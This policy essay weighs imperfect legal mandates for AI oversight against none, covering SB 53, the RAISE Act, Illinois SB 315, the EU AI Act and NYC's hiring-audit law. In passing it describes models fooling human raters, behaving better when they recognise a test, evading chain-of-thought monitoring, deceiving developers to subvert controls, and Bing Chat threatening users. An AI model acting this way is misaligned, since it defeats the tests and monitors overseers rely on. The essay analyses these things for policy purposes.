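# Is an imperfect mandated AI oversight method better than no mandate?

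## What an AI oversight mandate requires, and what it is compared with

AI oversight is the work people do to check or correct what an AI system does, either during training or after customers start using it. Large developers built up most of this work under their own policies, and legislators have since begun to write parts of it into law. The European Union's duties for the most capable models took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027.

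Researchers accept that every known way of overseeing an AI system has flaws, so governments have to decide whether to require an imperfect one. Supporters argue that a flawed requirement forces careless companies to do something, lets regulators learn their job, and gives legislators a rule to tighten later. Opponents answer that it entrenches weak practices and leads people to trust systems they should not. Both sides often argue about laws that nobody has passed, so it helps to begin with what existing laws contain.

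### Oversight methods and their flaws

An oversight method is a technique people use to check or correct what an AI system does, in training or in use. Four methods come up often in the policy debate.

In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. The raters can be fooled, so a model can learn to sound right when it is wrong.

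Capability testing checks whether a model can do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. Behaviour testing puts a model in a situation where it could cheat or deceive and records what it does. A model may fail a capability test only because the testers did not find the right prompt, and it may behave better in a behaviour test if it recognises that it is being tested.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it intends to misbehave. It works only while the written reasoning reflects what drives the answer, which may not last.

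In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer examines its systems, tests or records. The value of an audit depends on the question the auditor has to answer. A law can require the auditor to determine whether a model is safe or whether the company followed its own procedures, which are very different tasks.

### Four kinds of mandate

A mandate is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce. A company's safety policies and its promises to a president are not mandates, even if the company follows them.

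Mandates differ in which decisions they leave to the developer. Suppose the worry is that a coding model will put hidden flaws in the software it writes.

- A named-method mandate says which technique the developer must use. It might require a monitor to read the model's reasoning before anyone runs the code.
- A plan mandate makes the developer write, publish and follow its own account of how it will catch such flaws. The choice of technique stays with the developer.
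- A result mandate sets the outcome, for instance a maximum rate of hidden flaws, and lets the developer reach it by any route.
- A disclosure mandate makes the developer publish what it checked and what it found. A developer that checked nothing can comply by admitting it.

Each kind of mandate relies on a different party's knowledge. If the mandate names a method, the regulator has to pick the right technique, but inspection afterwards is fairly easy. A mandate to produce a plan requires less knowledge at the start, but somebody must be able to tell a serious plan from a thin one, or the plan is little more than paperwork. A disclosure mandate works only if readers can judge what is disclosed.

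Result mandates look the most attractive because they do not lock in any technique, but they need a trustworthy measurement of the result. For hidden misbehaviour by an AI model, that measurement would have to come from the same imperfect oversight methods, and measuring the rate of hidden flaws accurately is much of the problem.

Real statutes mix these kinds. The American state laws are plan mandates with disclosure duties attached.

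### What the laws and proposals contain

The table covers binding laws, one bill before Congress and the voluntary schemes that people often mention alongside them.

| Instrument | Covers | Requires | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California law) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; the plan duty falls on those with revenue above $500 million a year | A published safety plan that the developer must follow; reports on new models and on serious incidents | The Attorney General can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
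| RAISE Act (New York law) | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Nearly the same plan and reports, with faster incident reporting | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois law) | Same thresholds | Nearly the same plan and reports, plus a yearly outside audit | An independent auditor; the Attorney General can sue | In force 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
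| SB 813 (California) | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing of those who stay out, so it is not a mandate | Licensed assessors | No duty, so no start date |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing; risk mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
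| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | A detailed way to show compliance with Article 55 | The AI Office | Published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, a bill) | Three tiers by computing power, revenue and AI spending | A plan and yearly audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for very large ones | Private assessors with a federal licence; the Commerce Department | About a year after enactment, later for the assessments |
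| White House Accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of it legally enforceable | No public enforcer | Signed September 2026 |

California wrote the template that the other two states follow. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses third parties to assess risk, and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The tenth topic comes closest to oversight of the model itself. It covers risk from the developer's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

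The plan covers only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading control. The law does not cover a model that misleads many users in small ways.

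Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own published plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require an official to approve the plan, and the developer may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company that removed chain-of-thought monitoring from its plan would probably face no penalty if it published the change on time with an honest justification.

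New York ended up with almost the same law as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The bill text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) also requires plans to describe the ten topics "in detail", raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and sets up an office that can write implementing rules. The text mentions extra reporting and publication requirements for those rules, but not the choice of techniques.

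Earlier drafts of the New York law required a third-party audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois then adopted the idea in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification.

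The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed Act, requires an auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on plans and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan is any good, so a developer that closely followed a weak plan would pass.

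The FRONTIER Act would go further, but it is only a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction in the House and referral to committee on 23 July 2026. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a plan and a compliance audit much like those in Illinois. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this organization would judge at least every six months whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as mitigation good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

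This is close to a result mandate, but the standard contains no number, and the result is whatever a qualified assessor concludes after weighing benefits against risks. The assessor therefore has to decide how to measure the result, which the statute leaves open. The drafters seem to have expected this, since a licence applicant would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and a way to keep them current. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

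Europe takes a different approach, combining legal requirements with a voluntary code. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). They can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. The examples of evaluation in its safety chapter include red-teaming (attacks on the model by friendly testers), benchmarks, and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. The chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

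California's SB 813 and the White House Accord are in the table mainly because people cite them as if they were requirements. SB 813 offers developers an optional route through licensed assessors. The Accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026).

### How far the texts name a technique

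The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require outside audits, the only oversight method that any of the American texts makes compulsory by name. None of the three state laws names human-feedback training or chain-of-thought monitoring. They require developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, but let developers decide what the assessment consists of. In California and New York, a developer's plan must address the use of outside assessors, but the developer does not have to hire any.

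All three laws count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert "controls or monitoring" in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. This definition assumes that the developer monitors its models and runs such evaluations, but no provision specifically requires either. A developer that monitors less will also find fewer incidents to report.

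Article 55 is the partial exception. It names a family of techniques, adversarial testing, but requires the evaluation to reflect the state of the art and does not list particular tests. It is therefore a loose named-method mandate whose requirements can change without a new law.

So the complaint that governments are locking developers into particular flawed techniques fits present American laws poorly, but standards and federal regulations could change that. The plans that state laws require must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and a standard can name a technique even where the statute does not. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials would write minimum requirements for plans and for outside assessments within 180 days of enactment, and those could be general or very specific. Congressman Scott Franklin,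 a co-sponsor, praised the bill in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* because it "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". He was talking about which companies the bill covers, and what the regulations would require of those companies is undecided.

### Better than what?

People who argue about whether a flawed mandate is better than nothing usually have one of three alternatives in mind: no mandate at all, a better mandate later, or a better mandate now. The same mandate can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another.

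Suppose a company's models produce 100 dangerous behaviours a year, and the company catches 10 of them without a mandate. A proposed rule would require it to use a test that catches 30. Another existing test catches 60.

The weak rule adds 20 catches a year compared with no mandate, but produces 30 fewer a year than mandating the better test today. If the better mandate could only arrive in three years, passing the weak rule now would add 60 catches in the meantime, unless it delayed the better one. Each year of delay would mean 30 fewer catches, so a two-year delay would cancel the gain. If the company already caught 50 with its own method and dropped it to meet the rule, the weak rule would be worse than no mandate. This comparison omits a good deal, most importantly that tests lose value as models change.

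The value of a mandate over no mandate depends mainly on what developers do without being forced. California's legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. New York's findings repeat the point almost word for word. If that is right, SB 53 should be compared with an industry that already publishes some safety frameworks. The law's gain has to come from developers who publish little, and from the new penalty for breaking a published plan. A plan mandate is also unlikely to displace a better technique, because the developer picks the technique, whereas a named-method mandate carries the full risk of doing so.

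The baseline also changes as more laws pass. By the time New York's RAISE Act takes effect, California's SB 53 will have been in force for a year, and a company that complies with one will already do most of what the other requires. The RAISE Act should therefore be judged by what its faster incident reports and dedicated office add to SB 53, and the Illinois measure by what its audit adds.

*Against a better mandate later.* People who prefer to wait say that a rule written with more knowledge will be a better rule. Even if they are right, something has to protect the public in the meantime. The comparison also depends on whether a first law makes a second one come sooner or uses up the political will for it. New York dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act in the final negotiations, and another state enacted an audit requirement about seven months after Hochul signed the act. New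 York's law did not stop another state from requiring audits, but one case cannot show that it helped, and New York still has no audit requirement. California's legislature wrote in its findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

*Against a better mandate now.* The flawed rule is worse by definition, so the only question is whether the better rule is available. It may not be, either because legislators lack the votes, as seems to have happened with the New York audit, or because nobody knows how to write it, which is the trouble with a strict result mandate while the measurements remain poor. Showing that a better rule is possible is an argument for that rule, but opponents of AI legislation sometimes use it as an argument for having none. Supporters, in turn, tend to defend every weak clause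 of a bill on the ground that the bill as a whole is better than nothing.

The FRONTIER Act complicates the comparison. Its sponsors' summary says that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on the same subjects, and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the relevant laws. The bill would therefore act partly as a ceiling, which bars stricter requirements elsewhere, as well as a floor, which sets the minimum practice for every developer it covers.

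The federal duties would be heavier than any current state requirement for a very large developer, but they might be lighter for a smaller company. A company that has trained a model above the computing threshold, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $800 million on AI over three years must publish a plan under California law today. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fall below the spending threshold and owe no plan to anyone. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending is exempt from California's plan requirement but would be covered by the federal one.

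## What a legal minimum changes for developers who would otherwise do less

The most common argument for a legal minimum starts from competition between developers. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, gives an example in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three months, launches first and takes some of A's customers, so A cuts its testing to three months for the next model, then to two, then to one. Bores argues that a minimum standard for everyone would stop this decline.

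### The floor argument step by step

Oversight takes money and time. Testers need a nearly finished model, so a longer test usually means a later launch. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that competing companies come to treat safety work as friction, until the people who want to wait have to prove that a launch is dangerous. They base this on the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases show how organisations drift, but not how often drift ends in failure.

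The race argument also requires that a rival gain by skipping the work, and whether it does depends on its customers. A bank may well pay more for a properly tested coding model. But most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen are not the developer's customers, so buyers have little reason to pay for protection against those harms. The race argument is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary defects. Bores says that laboratories are already shortening their safety evaluations, though he gives no figures.

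A duty on every developer is supposed to remove the rival's advantage. If the law made everyone test for at least four months, A could test for four months without falling behind B. A plan mandate does much less, because B could publish a plan for three months of testing, follow it and still launch first. B would have to admit publicly that it tests for half as long as A, and it could not quietly cut the time further. These constraints have some value, but the argument from competition supports a common minimum, and the state laws in force or on the way mostly hold each developer to a minimum it chooses itself.

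Finally, the least careful developer should change the most, because it starts furthest below the legal minimum. Bores writes that New York's earlier cybersecurity rules "formalized what responsible companies already do", which implies that they changed little for those companies. He also cites the rules as proof that minimum standards work, since the Attorney General has won settlements under them and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This is decent evidence that the rules were enforceable and bearable, but it doesn't show whether companies suffered fewer breaches.

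### The benefit as a gap

The argument implies a way to measure what a floor is worth. For each developer, take the practice that the law requires and subtract what that developer would have done anyway. Multiply the difference by the risk that the developer's models carry, and by the chance that it complies. Then add up the developers:

benefit = sum of [risk × (required practice − practice without the rule) × chance of compliance]

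A developer that already does more than the law requires counts as zero. (If it does less because of the rule, that is a loss to subtract separately.)

Suppose a law requires developers to catch 40% of their models' dangerous behaviours, and all of them comply. The 40% figure is invented. "Risk" means the harm expected in a year if nobody checked anything.

| Developer | Risk | Caught without the law | Gap to 40% | Benefit |
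|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 50 | 35% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| Careless | 10 | 5% | 35 points | 3.5 |

The careless developer moves seven times as far as the middling one, but the benefit is only a little larger because its models carry a fifth of the risk. If the careless developer had a 50% chance of complying, its share of the benefit would halve to 1.75. If it fell below the law's size threshold, its share would be zero, however badly it behaved. The least careful developers move most only if the law covers them and they obey it.

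The law's value also depends on what the careful developer would do without it. If competition pushed that developer from 60% down to 30%, the same law would be worth 16 points instead of 6. The law should therefore be compared with what a developer would otherwise do in the years when it applies, which may differ a lot from what it did in the year when legislators voted. Most disputes about whether a legal minimum is worth having are about this baseline, which depends partly on whether another law would have passed and partly on what companies do voluntarily.

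### Salib's argument that the alternative is no law

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of most AI regulation. But in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (June 2025), he criticises writers he admires who agree that AI could cause disasters on a huge scale and want narrow laws against them, yet oppose each narrow bill that is proposed. He calls this a systematic error.

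Salib was arguing against Kevin Frazier, who had written against the RAISE Act, and against Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had objected to SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill of 2024, and wanted Congress to bar state AI laws altogether. Salib defended the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature had just passed. It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have sued for between $10 million and $30 million.

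Salib reports several objections to the bill. Words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" are vague. The Attorney General has few staff, and they may spend their time on the wrong cases. There may not be enough independent auditors for the audits the bill required. The fines may be too small to worry a large company and too large for a small one. Ball and Rozenshtein add that a patchwork of state laws would burden a national industry, and that one state's view of the right balance between risk and progress may differ from the country's.

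His main reply is that most of these complaints would apply to any law. Every statute has some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and any fixed fine hurts a small firm more than a big one. Broad wording also helps when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because it lets companies choose which ones to take. He adds that the $100 million threshold spared nearly all start-ups, and that neither bill allowed private lawsuits.

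This reply is only partly convincing, because an objection that applies to every law can still apply to one much more than to the rest. All regulators lack staff, but having too few people to read a document is a more serious problem than being busy. Salib also doesn't separately address the shortage of auditors, which is specific to one young profession rather than common to all laws.

He has a better answer to the worry about a patchwork of state laws. In June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one would have had no others to conflict with. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein were asking for a federal ban on state laws before any of this kind existed. Other states could copy the first law more easily than they could write their own, and Congress could still override them later if they did conflict.

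The case for the bill then depends on what would happen if it failed. Salib expected no federal safety law soon, because the Trump administration openly opposed such laws, and the proposed ban on state laws would have lasted ten years. He also thought the average AI bill was so bad that one picked at random from Congress would probably be worse than the RAISE Act. So the likely alternatives to a decent bill were no law or a worse one.

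His forecast about Congress has held up. More than a year later, the FRONTIER Act had only reached a House committee. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. The guess about copying also held up, since New York and Illinois both followed California's template and little of the feared patchwork has appeared.

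At the state level, the expectation of no law proved too pessimistic. SB 1047 failed in California in 2024, but the state enacted a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to act reasonably about the risk of large disasters as well as publish a plan, whereas SB 53 holds them to the plan they write. Salib might see SB 53 as the worse law he predicted, though critics of SB 1047 would probably see it as the improvement they had asked for.

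Salib's choice between this bill and nothing leaves out bargaining, which is what happened in New York. The governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act, and the final version has far lower penalties and no audit requirement. Dropping the audit also removed Frazier's worry about auditors, though not in a way that a supporter of audits would want. Opposition to a flawed bill can therefore change the bill without killing it. A critic who expects that outcome is not making the mistake that Salib describes, but a critic who wants Congress to block state laws when it has nothing to replace them with is still making it.

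The argument also gets weaker each time it succeeds, and it was at its strongest when no state had acted.

### What developers do without a duty

The other half of the baseline is what developers do voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to publish a framework. They count twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies are forerunners of the plans that state laws now require.

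So a bare duty to publish could change what companies disclose, at least for companies like the eight. It is less clear how much it changes their oversight, because a company may test without publishing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking skills without publishing the results. The organisation Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that three had published results of risk evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other ten test carefully in private or don't test at all.

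A published policy does not prove good practice, although some policies have had real effects. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant danger threshold. The protections made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous help and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic did this without a legal requirement, so a mandate to do the same would have changed almost nothing there at the time.

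Less than a year later, in February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these documents and the model for many others, and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. Semafor, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and helped develop the original policy, warned that giving up clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting.

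This is about the best evidence there is for the competition step of the floor argument. Company A in Bores's story has announced that it will not stand still while B catches up. The evidence is limited because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has an incentive to blame its rivals, and one revision by one company does not show how quickly promises weaken. But this promise was the most burdensome in the policy, and the company dropped it first.

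A legal minimum like those American states have enacted would not have saved the pause pledge. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers rewrite their plans, so a developer could also have dropped a pause pledge from its plan. To solve a collective action problem, a law has to bind all competitors to the same rule, and none of the three state laws requires anyone to pause.

Barkett and colleagues see another problem with relying on companies' own policies. The same organisation writes the policy, runs the tests and decides whether the results permit a launch. They compare this with the certification of the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees carried out much of the safety work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. They argue that a developer can complete every process it has promised and still drift towards failure, because each small relaxation stays within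 the rules. A plan mandate with no outside judge would not change that arrangement. Barkett and colleagues argue from analogy and accept that the three accidents cannot show how often such drift happens. Still, their argument is a reason not to treat "has a policy and follows it" as the top of the scale when measuring the gap.

### A floor that did not bind

Low compliance can cancel out a mandate's benefits. The best-documented case in AI regulation is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It covers software that helps choose job applicants, not the most capable AI models, but it does require a specific method for checking an AI system, and researchers and officials have since studied how it worked.

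The law requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

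For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students to look for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and asking employers to correct any errors, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) posted an audit.

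The paper explains why the missing reports can't be read as a 95% failure rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. It can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit and is hiding it. The paper's title is its term for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply and can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

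The employers' answers fit this account. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had complied by no longer using such tools for New York jobs, so the law did change that employer's conduct. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell University graduates. The students also submitted no applications, so they would have missed notices that arrive only after someone applies.

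A larger search found more audits, but still none for most big companies. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures is an upper limit on the share of companies missing a required public audit. The city keeps no central register, and some employers erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address.

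The reports that did appear look suspiciously good. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not publishing may be the rational choice. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but a bad published ratio can help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law. However, employers that don't publish risk a fine, which the researchers put at up to $547,500 a year. Employers with bad results still have the most reason not to publish, so the legal minimum had the least effect on the tools that most needed checking.

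The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

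Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on this law, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to send the complaint to the employer it was about. They also say the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits. If so, the department missed most of the potential problems among the companies that were easiest to check, and the review offers little evidence about employers that had published no audits.

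The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it acted mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This answer is weak because applicants usually cannot tell that a tool has scored them, and their calls to the hotline get lost. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and staff, and a focus that includes decisions made by algorithms.

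The laws for the largest AI developers avoid the worst of these faults. California's SB 53 applies to companies above fixed thresholds for computing and revenue, so a company can't escape it by saying its model only advises. There are also few such companies, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each has posted a plan, which nobody could do for every employer in New York.

SB 53 also has Local Law 144's other faults. Local Law 144 required employers to measure bias but not to reduce it, and SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe their oversight but does not require that oversight to be good. Job applicants cannot see the software that rejects them, and the public cannot see whether a developer ran the internal checks in its plan unless an employee speaks up or, in Illinois from 2028, an auditor finds out. California's maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2%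 of annual revenue for even the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

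## How a first mandate teaches regulators and creates assessors

New York City's hiring law gave the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection a new duty, and the department missed most of the potential problems at the companies it checked. Critics see such a record as a reason not to give agencies duties they can't carry out. Supporters of early mandates reply that officials learn to judge AI companies through practice, so a government that wants competent regulators in a few years has to give them work now, even if the first rules are poor.

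### From a legal duty to a skilled regulator

The argument is that a legal duty makes developers produce reports, which the government hires people to read. These officials get better at the job as they compare developers and ask them questions. If the duty also makes developers pay for outside checks, new firms form to sell them. When legislators later want a stricter rule, they have officials who can help write it and assessors who can apply it.

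Hiring depends on the budget, so a poor oversight method makes little difference to it. How much officials learn from a poor method depends on what they can see. Suppose a law requires every developer to run the same test of whether its models plant hidden flaws in code, but some models can tell that they are being tested. Developers A and B report that their models planted flaws in 0% of cases, and C reports 4%. An official who sees only these percentages will think that A and B have the safer models. An official who can also read the transcripts may notice that A's and B's models remarked on being tested. That official will then know that the zeros are weak evidence of safety and that the next test needs to be harder for models to recognize.

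Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, described a simpler case in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). When an agent books a flight, older tests check only whether the final booking is correct. The agent may have made a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who goes through all its steps would find it. This work takes skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it forced its way to an answer or failed because the question was faulty.

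A regulator can learn a lot from a flawed test if the mandate requires disclosure of the full test records and the government pays for people who can understand them. The regulator would learn much less if the mandate required only the publication of a single score.

A poor method does the most harm to the market for assessors, because assessment firms learn to supply what the law makes companies buy. New York City's hiring law created work for auditors, and it required them to produce a table of impact ratios. An assessor who spends three years checking whether developers followed their own plans will get good at that, but may still not know how to detect a model that hides what it is doing.

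### Winter and Bullock's case for starting early

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) make the fullest case for building regulatory capacity before anyone needs it. Capacity here means staff, legal powers, information and outside assessors. Their strategy, as set out in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, on the scale of the industrial revolution or more.
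- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with that much importance for national security will need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

The argument about timing depends on the last assumption. Winter and Bullock (2026) say that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. If governments start only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

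Events in 2026 give this some support. According to IFP, the federal government had more than a year's warning that AI models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the White House still had to assemble a task force in a hurry. Weeks later, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure had no access to the model.

Building a single test can also take a long time. In February 2025 the company Scale AI announced a partnership with the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the partners published their first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark as a way for agencies to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The centre's mandate, name and leadership changed during those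 20 months, so some of the delay may have been unrelated to the difficulty of the work.

Winter and Bullock's conclusion cuts both ways. They want governments to start several things now:

- duties to report to a government office, and to publish whatever is not sensitive
- protection for whistleblowers
- government testing of models
- outside audits, once the reporting works

They also want governments to avoid heavy rules for now, because officials have been bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to change. They suggest a law could require companies to reduce risks while leaving them broad discretion over how.

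Supporters of SB 53 can therefore cite the essay, and so can opponents of a law that would require every developer to use chain-of-thought monitoring. The essay's preferred audit is more ambitious than the one in Illinois because it would check whether a company's policies are adequate as well as whether the company follows them.

Winter and Bullock say the burden of reporting is tiny. Their example is a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have made developers report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea when the department asked for comments. The government abandoned the rule anyway, after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

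They go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on capacity, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. That follows only if the first assumption is right. Someone who thinks transformative AI is far off has no reason to accept the spending argument, but could still accept the five emails.

They also consider the objection that regulators with more power will find excuses to use it. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that the proposed powers are mostly for gathering information. This reply is more convincing for reporting duties than for a large federal testing centre, because politicians may want to control the centre's findings.

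### Duties that produce evidence

Many politicians and researchers want good evidence of harm before they regulate. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring evidence first is the wrong order, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to withhold it.

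In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some legal advice warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's worried email can help the other side in a lawsuit. If companies follow that advice, the evidence a government is waiting for may never be written down.

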